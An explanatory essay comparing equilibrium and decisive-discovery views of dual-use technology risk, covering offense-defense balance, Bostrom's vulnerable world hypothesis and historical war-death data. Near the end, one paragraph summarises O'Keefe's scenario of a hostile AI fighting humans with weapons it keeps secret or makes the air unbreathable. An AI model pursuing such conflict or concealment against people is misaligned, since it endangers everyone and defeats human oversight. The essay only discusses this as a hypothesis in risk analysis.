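# Balance after spread or one decisive discovery: two ways of reasoning about dual-use technology risk

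## Two ways of reasoning about powerful discoveries

People who try to predict the effects of a new technology with both peaceful and destructive uses usually expect one of two outcomes. Some expect the technology to spread and a new balance to form after a rough period, as rivals copy it and defenders find ways to reduce its effect. Others expect the discovery itself to be decisive, either because whoever has it first will win or because everyone will have it and nobody will be safe. This disagreement appears in debates on nuclear weapons, poison gas, code-breaking, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. It is often about more than the technology, since two people can accept the same engineering facts and still disagree about how long copying takes, what defense costs, or how much work is needed to turn a discovery into something usable.

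In a hypothetical case, chemists at a recycling firm develop an enzyme that dissolves the plastic insulation on electric cables. Scrap dealers want it because it frees the copper without burning anything, but anyone who sprays it on a substation's cables can black out a town. An engineer at a power company expects foreign laboratories to reproduce the enzyme within a few years, utilities to switch to a plastic it can't dissolve, and the blackouts to become a nuisance like copper theft. A general in the country that holds the enzyme sees a chance to black out every rival's grid at once and dictate terms before any of them can start replacing cables. A police chief thinks about the day when anyone with a brewing kit can make it.

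### Dual use

Dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree (explosives are used in mining, and rockets carry satellites), so the label alone is not very informative. Scholars of arms control learn more by asking two further questions.

One factor is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Heavy guns and armor make a battleship easy to recognize, but a military drone may look just like a farmer's. An outsider can also consider how a state develops the technology, where it deploys it, and how fast it could convert one kind into the other. The distinction can become easier or harder to make over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, in large part because the Soviet space program and missile force used the same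 boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that would have let outsiders tell them apart. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. The two powers then limited long-range missiles without any on-site inspection.

The other question is how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Uranium enrichment is expensive and separate from other industries, so an inspector who sees all of an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry, whereas an inspector in a drone factory may learn a great deal about other weapons and products. That helps explain why many states accept intrusive nuclear inspections, and why diplomats have made almost no progress on limiting drones and cyber weapons, where the military and civilian versions look alike and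 the technology is widely used. The Biological Weapons Convention does ban weapons that pose the same difficulties, but its members have no good way to verify one another's compliance.

The cable enzyme would do badly on both counts, because scrap dealers and saboteurs would use the same kind of vat and every recycler would own one. Apart from the effect on treaties, this means that nobody could say with confidence who holds the capability as a weapon. *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), an early American essay on atomic strategy, describes a concealed monopoly in which the powers agree to suppress the bomb and one of them secretly keeps it. Brodie counted this among the most disastrous situations imaginable for peace.

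### Balance, victory or ruin

The equilibrium view is that spread, imitation and countermeasures will lead to a new and tolerable balance. It starts from diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to others. In *Double or Nothing?*, Montgomery (2020) writes that a state can buy a technology, beg for it, steal it or copy it. Export controls slow diffusion but don't stop it. North Korea was a prime target of such controls and still built nuclear weapons after 20 to 25 years of trying.

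Meanwhile, the people threatened by a new weapon adapt. Navies adopted iron armor to counter the explosive shell of the 1830s, and gunmakers then built guns that could pierce it. Submarines led to depth charges and underwater listening gear. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience in Washington that, so far at least, people had found a counter to every weapon.

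That claim is too generous as history. Bullets were still killing soldiers in great numbers in 1945, some five centuries after the first hand-held guns, and the defenders of London never found a way to stop a V-2 rocket in flight. But a balance can hold without a defence if it rests on fear of retaliation. Brodie argued that an attacker who must expect retaliation against its own cities gains little by destroying the enemy's a few hours earlier. He thought that a good chance of retaliation, or a belief in that chance, was enough. The threat is believable when a country has what strategists call a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate even after absorbing a first attack. So a person who holds the equilibrium view may be betting on better cable insulation or on mutual fear. These bets are quite different, because insulation also works against an attacker too irrational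 to be deterred.

On the decisive-discovery view, one discovery can settle the outcome before any balance forms. The names of the two views are convenient labels, not the names of schools with members, and the same person may well hold one view about rockets and the other about germs.

The decisive-discovery view takes two forms. In the winner's version, the first holder gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This is what the general hopes for. In the ruin version, the capability spreads and its use devastates everyone. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

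Treating the two versions as one causes confusion, because spread removes the danger in the winner's version but creates it in the ruin version. If each holder of the enzyme has a 1 percent chance per year of using it for mass sabotage, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* holders. This is 1 percent for a single holder, just under 10 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. Someone who fears the general would give the recipe to rival governments, while someone who shares the police chief's fear would keep it secret and accept the general's monopoly.

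Believers in deterrence reject the formula's assumption that holders ignore one another. If ten governments can all retaliate, each has a reason to hold back, and the yearly risk from each may fall from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. Ten holders would then pose less total risk than one did before. Whether restraint grows faster than the number of holders depends a good deal on who they are. Brodie assumed that a victim would know its attacker, partly because in 1946 there were only two or three major powers to suspect. The threat of retaliation is much less effective against a hundred anonymous brewers, some of whom have no city to lose.

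### What attack and defense cost

Both views depend on an estimate of whether attacking costs less than defending. For given parties and aims, the offense-defense balance is the ratio *A*/*D*, where *D* is what the defender has spent and *A* is the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen degree of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defense, so the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it similarly, for attackers who want to take territory. A high ratio favors the defender. If $2,000 worth of enzyme can defeat $200,000 worth of fencing and guards at a substation, the balance is 1:100.

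In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) calls Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, the classic work on the offense-defense balance. Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset a given sum spent on attack, and whether it is better to strike first. Glaser and Kaufmann, and later Garfinkel and Dafoe, treat the advantage of striking first as a separate matter, which leaves only the cost ratio.

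Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, partly because small shifts in strength then matter more. Suppose a state goes from having twice its neighbor's forces to having half. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage to conquer, neither side can conquer the other before or after the reversal. If they need only 1.5:1, the state could have conquered its neighbor before the reversal and can be conquered by it afterward. Where attack is easy, then, a small shift tempts a declining state to fight before it grows weaker still. States that only believe the offense is strong behave the same way, and in Van Evera's three case studies the perceived balance between offense and defense had larger effects than the real one. So a false belief in the winner's version could start a war that the technology gave nobody good reason to fight.

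James Fearon disputes the thesis, arguing that easy conquest should make leaders more careful because losing then means losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who reasoned that way. Three cases are few, however, and scholars still dispute whether anyone can measure the offense-defense balance well enough to test such claims.

The ratio also depends on more than the weapon itself. Van Evera traces it to military doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances as well as technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if no new weapon appears. In their example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the half wall.

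### What "equilibrium" can mean

People switch between two meanings of the word equilibrium. In game theory, it means a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Montgomery's definition of strategic stability is similar in that no party has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of concern that a competitor might gain by using strategic weapons first in a crisis. More loosely, equilibrium means that harm stays within bounds. For example, locks and lockpicks keep changing, but burglary does most households no serious harm.

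A balance can last without being one that people can live with, and the reverse is also possible. On the Western Front of the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. For long stretches neither army could gain by leaving its trenches, yet men still died in enormous numbers. A conqueror whom nobody can overthrow also meets the game theorist's definition of equilibrium, so the view that one discovery decides the winner ends in a stable state too. The equilibrium view is therefore only worth arguing over if it claims both that the balance lasts and that people can live with it.

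Even a balance that seems to pass on both counts may be a bad one. Two states that deter each other but run a 1 percent risk of accidental war every year have about a 40 percent chance of at least one within fifty years, even though neither would gain by disarming alone in any single year. Similarly, if every town paid the enzyme's holders to leave its substation in peace, the lights would stay on and nobody would have a reason to stop paying, but the arrangement would still be a protection racket.

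### Five quantities to watch

Cases as different as poison gas and computer code are easier to compare using the same five quantities: the monopoly period, the adaptation time, the number of holders, the damage per use, and the inputs needed beyond the discovery.

The monopoly period is the time during which only one actor holds a capability. The winner's version can come true only if this period lasts longer than the holder needs to turn the discovery into a victory. If the general needs five years to prepare an attack on every rival's grid, two years of sole access to the enzyme help him little.

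Adaptation time is the time defenders need to field a countermeasure that works. It can be short once people try. Brodie complained that American warships at Pearl Harbor had been almost defenseless against aircraft. The Navy's ordnance chief estimated that the older battleships' close-in antiaircraft effectiveness rose a hundredfold over about the next two years. Much of the earlier delay came from admirals who had denied for years that aircraft were a serious threat to battleships. Replacing cable takes longer than changing a gun mounting. If the enzyme recipe leaks in year two and the utilities finish replacing their insulation in year eight, the grid is vulnerable for six years.

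What happens in those six years depends on the number of holders and the damage per use. A hundred holders who each carry out 0.01 attacks a year will produce about six attacks in that time. If each attack cuts power to one town for a week, six are bad, but a country survives them easily. If the enzyme comes from a living microbe that keeps spreading from cable to cable, one attack may be enough to ruin the country. The ruin version needs either damage that spreads like this or a very large number of holders.

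Using a discovery also takes materials, production, delivery, organization, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing. Montgomery distinguishes an invention, which can spread, from an innovation, which is an invention put to use. A military that acquires a foreign invention may lack the money, experts, supporting technologies or flexibility to use it, and may even end up worse off for having tried. In one of his examples, Soviet help led China to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium for its first nuclear weapon, yet one analysis suggests that China could have tested its own plutonium bomb at about the same time without help. Brodie similarly argued that a state's ability to use the atomic bomb depended on much besides the number in stock, above all on the delivery vehicle. In 1946, only airplanes could bombard a target more than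 200 miles away.

Single-key reasoning is the error of leaving out these inputs, so that the discovery alone seems to settle the outcome, as if one key were enough to open the door. Critics say both versions of the decisive-discovery view make this error. The general talks as though having the enzyme guaranteed victory, and the police chief talks as though everyone who reads the recipe will be able to carry out an attack.

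The charge is stronger against the general than against the police chief, because its strength depends on how scarce the other inputs are. The general needs trained crews at thousands of substations on the same night, without any of his rivals noticing, and then an army or a strong enough threat to force a surrender during the blackout. The saboteur the police chief fears needs a vat, a garden sprayer and a way over one fence. Much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which require an unusual amount of other inputs.

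## The easy-nuclear-bomb thought experiment

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his alternative history, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The discovery is the same as in real life, but a bomb-maker needs almost nothing besides knowledge of it.

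### Secrecy, bans and confiscation

Bostrom's thought experiment starts from real events. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, he also realizes that a battery, some metal and some glass are enough to make a nuclear bomb.

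Szilard tries secrecy first. Other physicists will soon have the same idea, so he has to persuade them not to publish. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them means more people will know how to make the bomb. As physics advances, finding the method takes less talent, until any inventive science student could do it.

Szilard turns to Albert Einstein, they write to President Roosevelt, and the government takes them seriously. In reality, the government responded by building the bomb. In the alternative history, it might instead ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, without being able to say why. Suppose the ban survives political and legal challenges. University physics departments close, leaving many clever, resentful people wondering what the government is hiding. Some of them work out the secret, and a few tell their colleagues to show that they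 know it. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes it. If each of 1,000 dismissed physicists had only a 1 in 200 chance of giving the secret away, the chance that all of them would keep quiet is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Even if they all did, spies and careless employees could leak it from the government laboratories, and scientists abroad would discover it on their own.

The last resort would be to take away the ingredients. The public would probably support that after a few cities were destroyed, but no government could get rid of metal. It could ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries from the police. Nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many more cities. The survivors would leave the remaining cities and live without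 electricity or glass. They would live among informers and face police raids, and the authorities might execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together a bomb from the rubble. Even then, people would remember how to make one, or rediscover it once they had relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

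The thought experiment shows that a single discovery could ruin the world in principle, but it isn't evidence that any real discovery would. Bostrom gets his result by assuming away the need for materials, production and tacit knowledge, the same inputs that people overlook when they treat one discovery as decisive. Critics of that reasoning have to accept the logic of the thought experiment and can dispute only how likely it is that such an easy method exists.

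### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are those that are moderately harmful or do both good and harm, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that draws it. Nobody can put a ball back. He counts nuclear weapons as a gray ball and thinks people have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

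The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one. It has three features:

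- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
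- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government. Even people who hate surveillance might accept a good deal of it to prevent the occasional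 destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability opens when someone finds the dangerous method, and closes when people can protect themselves at a reasonable cost or when technology regresses so far that nobody can use the method any more. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, but it may still survive by changing the default condition. Bostrom therefore allows for the adaptation that the equilibrium view relies on, but he doesn't assume that it will come in time, or at all.

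### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nuclear bombs are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Only one group has to succeed, so he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo are real examples of such groups, and both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

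In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Suppose that missile submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider radius, and that nobody could detect a missile launch. Neither superpower would then have had a secure second-strike capability. Whichever fired first would have survived relatively unharmed, or might at least have thought it would, so each would have had a reason to fire first out of fear that the other would. Hope of gain could create a similar incentive if a new technology made land or raw materials worth conquering again.

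Type 2b involves a great many people who each do a little damage because they benefit from it. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday driving and farming might warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius without giving any driver or farmer a weapon. Bostrom also imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would be enough to persuade that many people.

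Type 0 is an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the calculated 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The world was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere. Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, had known of a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested anyway for fear of Hitler, he would class that as Type 2a.

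Only Type 1 requires a destructive capability to spread widely. Type 2b also requires wide use, but of something ordinary and useful. Type 2a can arise between two states, and Type 0 in a single laboratory. Restricting a technology to a few actors therefore protects well against bombs that people could make at home, but poorly against a first strike, and not at all against a first test that ignites the atmosphere.

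### What a balance would have to achieve

Suppose that 100 million people can make a weapon and that one in a million of them would use it once. The expected number of attacks is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100. If police, controls on materials and other safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks, the expected number that get through is 1, and if they stop 99.99 percent, it is 0.01. If attacks are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the expected number that get through. This chance is 63 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

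Whether stopping 99 percent of attacks is enough depends on how much damage each one does. Civilization would survive the loss of one city. Even 100 bombs that each killed a million people would kill 100 million, far short of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. They would meet his definition only if the world economy shrank by more than half for over a decade as people fled the cities. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use such a bomb, which would mean over 8,000 attackers if everyone on earth could make one. With moderately easy bio-doom, one successful attack is enough, so even a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 100 attempts would leave devastation more likely than not.

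If there are 100 attempts every year, stopping 99.99 percent of them still leaves a risk of about 1 percent a year, which accumulates like the risk of accidental war between two states that deter each other. To keep the total risk at 1 percent over fifty years, defenders would have to stop all but two in every million attempts. No state comes near that rate in preventing murder. Deterrence wouldn't achieve it either, because it doesn't work on the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. A tolerable balance against such a weapon would probably require reducing the damage per use, for example with vaccines and air filters, or making the weapon difficult to build once more.

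The least certain number in this calculation is the one-in-a-million share of people willing to attack, which nobody has measured. Bostrom supports it with the diversity of human character, arguing that some small fraction of people would choose any act, however self-defeating. He points to hackers who have held city services to ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. If the true figure were one in a billion, the same 100 million people would produce 0.1 expected attacks, and the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent even with no policing. Real attacks would also not be independent, because the first would give other people the idea and make governments and neighbors much more watchful. A weapon that takes a team of five would be harder to build, since 100 willing people make at most 20 teams and would have to find one another without approaching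 an informer.

Bostrom's answer to Type 1 is much better policing. In his example, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. To prevent first strikes and runaway warming, he looks to global governance strong enough to compel states. Both would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning, so he argues that the capacity might have to exist before anyone discovers the danger.

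### Can people see the black ball coming?

Drawing balls from an urn is a poor model of invention if people can foresee which technologies are dangerous before developing them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that they can, at least in part, because engineers develop every technology step by step from neighboring ones. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies, as strategy games do with technology trees, then mark the dangerous branches and avoid developing them. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who has a good idea of what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail.

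Bostrom had already amended the urn along these lines. He writes that the balls might have textures that hint at their colors, and that elastic bands might tie some of them together, so that pulling out one drags others along. He therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first if possible.

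A map also has to be kept from people who would misuse it. Szilard knows exactly where the danger lies, but he can't steer other physicists away from it without showing it to them. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself add to the danger for this reason. A map would help most early on, while a few funders and laboratories could still choose another direction. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, not criticisms of them, which seems right on this point.

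Ćirković's other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He thinks Bostrom's readers too easily assume that it is a fixed set of people. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of would-be destroyers. If so, resisting totalitarianism would reduce their number, and mass surveillance might increase it. That possibility is a problem for anyone who proposes surveillance as the solution, although a novel is weak evidence of how many people are radicalized this way.

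In his original paper, Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing people a future black ball would require. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering the four powers of ten below the residual's present size. Halving the residual then prevents catastrophe only if the required number is between half the present size and the full present size. The chance of that is log₁₀2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent.

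This works as an average over unknown technologies. Once the technology is known and defenses are in place, halving the residual can matter much more. In the example where one attack is expected to get past the police, halving the residual lowers the chance of an attack from 63 to 39 percent, as much as halving the share of attempts that the police miss.

### Ruin without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim worries about the white and gray balls. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a dangerous landscape in search of rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, as in Bostrom's hypothesis, but it may also dig so carelessly that the ground collapses on it. The digging represents how technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs all its parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ).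 For a hundred parts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of failure, this is 9.5 percent.

Parts of real systems often fail together, which can be worse than failing separately. After the 2011 Japanese tsunami, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory. Police can't prevent a collapse that nobody intends, so Manheim calls for investment in technologies that make systems more resilient.

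The formula applies to systems without spare parts, but engineers build computer networks that keep working when components fail. Manheim answers that a firm pays for only part of the damage when it fails, so it spends too little on resilience. He also says his hypothesis fails if any of several assumptions is wrong, such as the assumption that failures will remain hard to foresee.

Bostrom can accept most of this. Manheim regards a fragile world as one kind of vulnerable world, and it closely resembles Type 2b, in which many actors each add a little to a common danger. Fragility is a bigger problem for the equilibrium view, because countermeasures also create new dependencies. If every utility guards against the cable enzyme by using plastic from the same supplier, a fire at that supplier's plant could leave them all without cable.

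### Who would hold the power?

A person can accept that the world is vulnerable and still reject Bostrom's remedies. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wants security policy to protect humankind as a whole, and warns that the usual framework of national security could even make threats to human survival worse. This is a problem for a plan that relies on states to do the policing, and Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that stronger control at home could well make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. This is one reason he also asks for global governance. He adds that a single superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would in theory be enough for his hypothesis, but to other countries this would look much like one nation's security policy.

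Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are uneasy even about protecting "humanity", because someone has to decide what humanity is and what it needs. People have committed much violence in its name, and a global security elite could pass off its own interests as everyone's. They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat has a direct cause, while a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later, so emergency measures against risks could spread much further than anyone wanted. They consider Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example of where this leads.

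Bostrom lists many of the same dangers, including despots whom nobody can overthrow and a world government that adopts a bad ideology. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle international disputes that could end in devastation. Ćirković, who shares the worry about totalitarianism, thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom suggests become more intrusive only as the threat grows.

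That defense is weaker than it looks, because if the system has to be ready before anyone has seen the danger, nobody can yet say how large the danger is or how much intrusion it justifies. Bostrom admits that even a system on standby carries a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". His more modest proposals require much less trust. They include background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. But he says these would protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

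## War deaths since 1400 and the argument from adaptation

Bostrom's easy bomb is imaginary, but people have made real discoveries with destructive uses for centuries, and historians have counted many of the war dead. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, uses those counts as evidence for the equilibrium view. On his chart, the share of the world's people who die in war each year swings widely between 1400 and 2013 but has almost no long-run trend. The share was about the same in 1640, when armies had horses, swords and muskets, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. No technology introduced after 1650 pushed it far outside its earlier range.

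Tabarrok adds two shorter records. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and inventions such as public-key encryption have changed how people use it, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects a new technology, including AI, to upset the balance bears the burden of proof. The computing record is the weaker of the two because governments keep most of their hacking secret and because the record ends before the arrival of recent AI systems that find software flaws.

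### Where the numbers come from

The death rates come from the Conflict Catalog, which the political scientist Peter Brecke compiled from many historical studies. It covers 3,708 conflicts, according to the OER Project, which publishes history lessons. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) presents the catalog as a yearly series. That series ends in 2000, so the last 13 years on Tabarrok's chart must come from another source.

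Brecke includes political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year, and tries to count both soldiers and civilians, including those who died of hunger and disease. He calls the catalog unfinished and could easily believe it would grow by 20 percent or more. Our World in Data enters the minimum of 32 deaths where he found no estimate, so a war that killed 20,000 people could be recorded as killing 32. The gaps are worst for the distant past and for places outside Europe, so the early rates are probably too low. Filling the gaps would therefore more likely reveal a long decline than a long rise, which would not weaken Tabarrok's optimism.

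The chart also makes changes in the death rate look smaller than they were, because its vertical axis rises by powers of ten. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives rates from the chart of about 2 deaths per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000, about 150 during the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. The hundredfold difference between 2 and 200 takes up only two steps on the axis. In a world of 2.3 billion people, roughly the population in 1940, that is the difference between 46,000 and 4.6 million deaths a year.

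Even 200 per 100,000 is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15,000 per 100,000. Nothing in the record comes close to that, but a weapon that physicists know how to build and nobody has wanted wouldn't show up there. In a reply to Tabarrok, the writer gwern gives the example of a bomb of several thousand megatons. It would be useless to anyone who planned to keep living on Earth, and only a few governments have ever been able to consider one.

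### Why a balance might return

Tabarrok suggests that the rate stays stable because attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers have secrets of their own to protect. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and threatens the same people. He calls this theory underdeveloped, and one of his readers, Wei Dai, found an exception in the post's opening example, a madman who wants to destroy the world with a germ and has nothing to defend. A saboteur spraying cable enzyme would usually have nothing to defend either.

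He has since added an explanation based on prices, which starts with the fear of "peak oil". In the 1970s, and again in the early 2000s, many people predicted that civilization would collapse as oil ran short. The price reached a record in 2008, but civilization did not collapse. The forecasters had extrapolated the rising price without allowing for the substitutes that a high price would make worthwhile. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker who can do the same job with $150 worth of vegetable oil will buy that instead.

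Suppose that $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any working defense that costs less than the ship, so its loss per carrier can't exceed the price of the cheapest such defense. If jammers and guns that stop the drones cost $500 million per carrier, the navy will spend that much and keep the carriers that a simple forecast would have it lose. More valuable targets justify more expensive defenses, which makes the balance partly self-correcting. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

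This limit on losses holds only if a countermeasure exists, the defender has time to field it, and the first attack is survivable. If the cheapest working defense costs $12 billion, the navy loses less by giving up the $10 billion carrier. If the defense takes three years to field and the enemy sinks one carrier a year, the navy loses $30 billion before the defense is in place. If the first attack sinks the whole fleet and the country surrenders, the price of jammers no longer matters. The United States has survived the murder of four presidents and could learn from each one, but a germ that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

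The limit can also be very high. A navy that spends $500 million to defeat $10,000 worth of drones spends 50,000 times as much as its attacker, an enormous change in the offense-defense balance even if no ship sinks. The price argument therefore supports the hope that people can live with the result, but not the claim in the title of Tabarrok's earlier post. An attacker who can cheaply vary the weapon may also make the defender pay repeatedly. One reader worried that hundreds of new viruses would require hundreds of vaccines. Another accepted that an equilibrium comes in the long run, but asked how long it takes and how much harm happens in the meantime. He estimated that better logistics gave the Mongols a 60-year lead.

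### What a death rate leaves out

O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that people talk about the offense-defense balance too loosely, but he doubts that deaths measure it. Scholars of the subject expect more wars when attack is easy and longer wars when defense is strong, so a shift in either direction might leave the death rate unchanged. Ten short wars that kill 100,000 people each leave as many dead as two long wars that kill 500,000 each. Better treatment of wounds and disease can also hide the effect of deadlier weapons.

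O'Keefe prefers to measure territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This may mean conquest has become easier over the very long run. But large states also depend on roads, taxes and clerks, and the number of independent states has risen steeply since 1945, so territory is an imperfect measure too.

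He next objects that a temporary advantage can be enough. A state that can overpower its neighbor for ten years may conquer it permanently, and the conqueror's later need to defend itself does not help the neighbor. An attacker who expects the advantage to be short also has a reason to hurry. Such events barely change a global death rate. In a world of 500 million, killing an entire people of 10,000 adds 2 deaths per 100,000 for one year.

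O'Keefe is mainly concerned with a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, where he thinks the attacker might not have to defend against its own weapons. An AI that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself. It might also keep its inventions secret, or design weapons that people can't operate. That would remove the two things that usually restore a balance, the attacker's fear of its own weapon and the victim's ability to copy it. This scenario depends on the large assumption that the AI can already do without people.

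He also says that conflicts that killed more than 20 people per 100,000 seem to have become steadily more common since 1600, and that the two world wars were the first in about 300 years to compare with the Thirty Years' War. If the worst outcomes matter most, these rising peaks matter more than the flat average. But he judged the trend by eye from the chart, and the missing early data make the older peaks look lower than they were.

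One of his readers explains the peaks differently. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the country's people. If England held 1 percent of the world's population, that was 45 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, or about 5 a year over nine years of war. In the wars that began in 1914 and 1939, much of the world fought at the same time, so even a lower death rate in each country produced a higher global peak. The peaks may therefore reflect more connected wars rather than deadlier weapons. That is little reassurance to anyone worried about everyone being ruined at once, because connected wars leave fewer places intact than separate local wars do.

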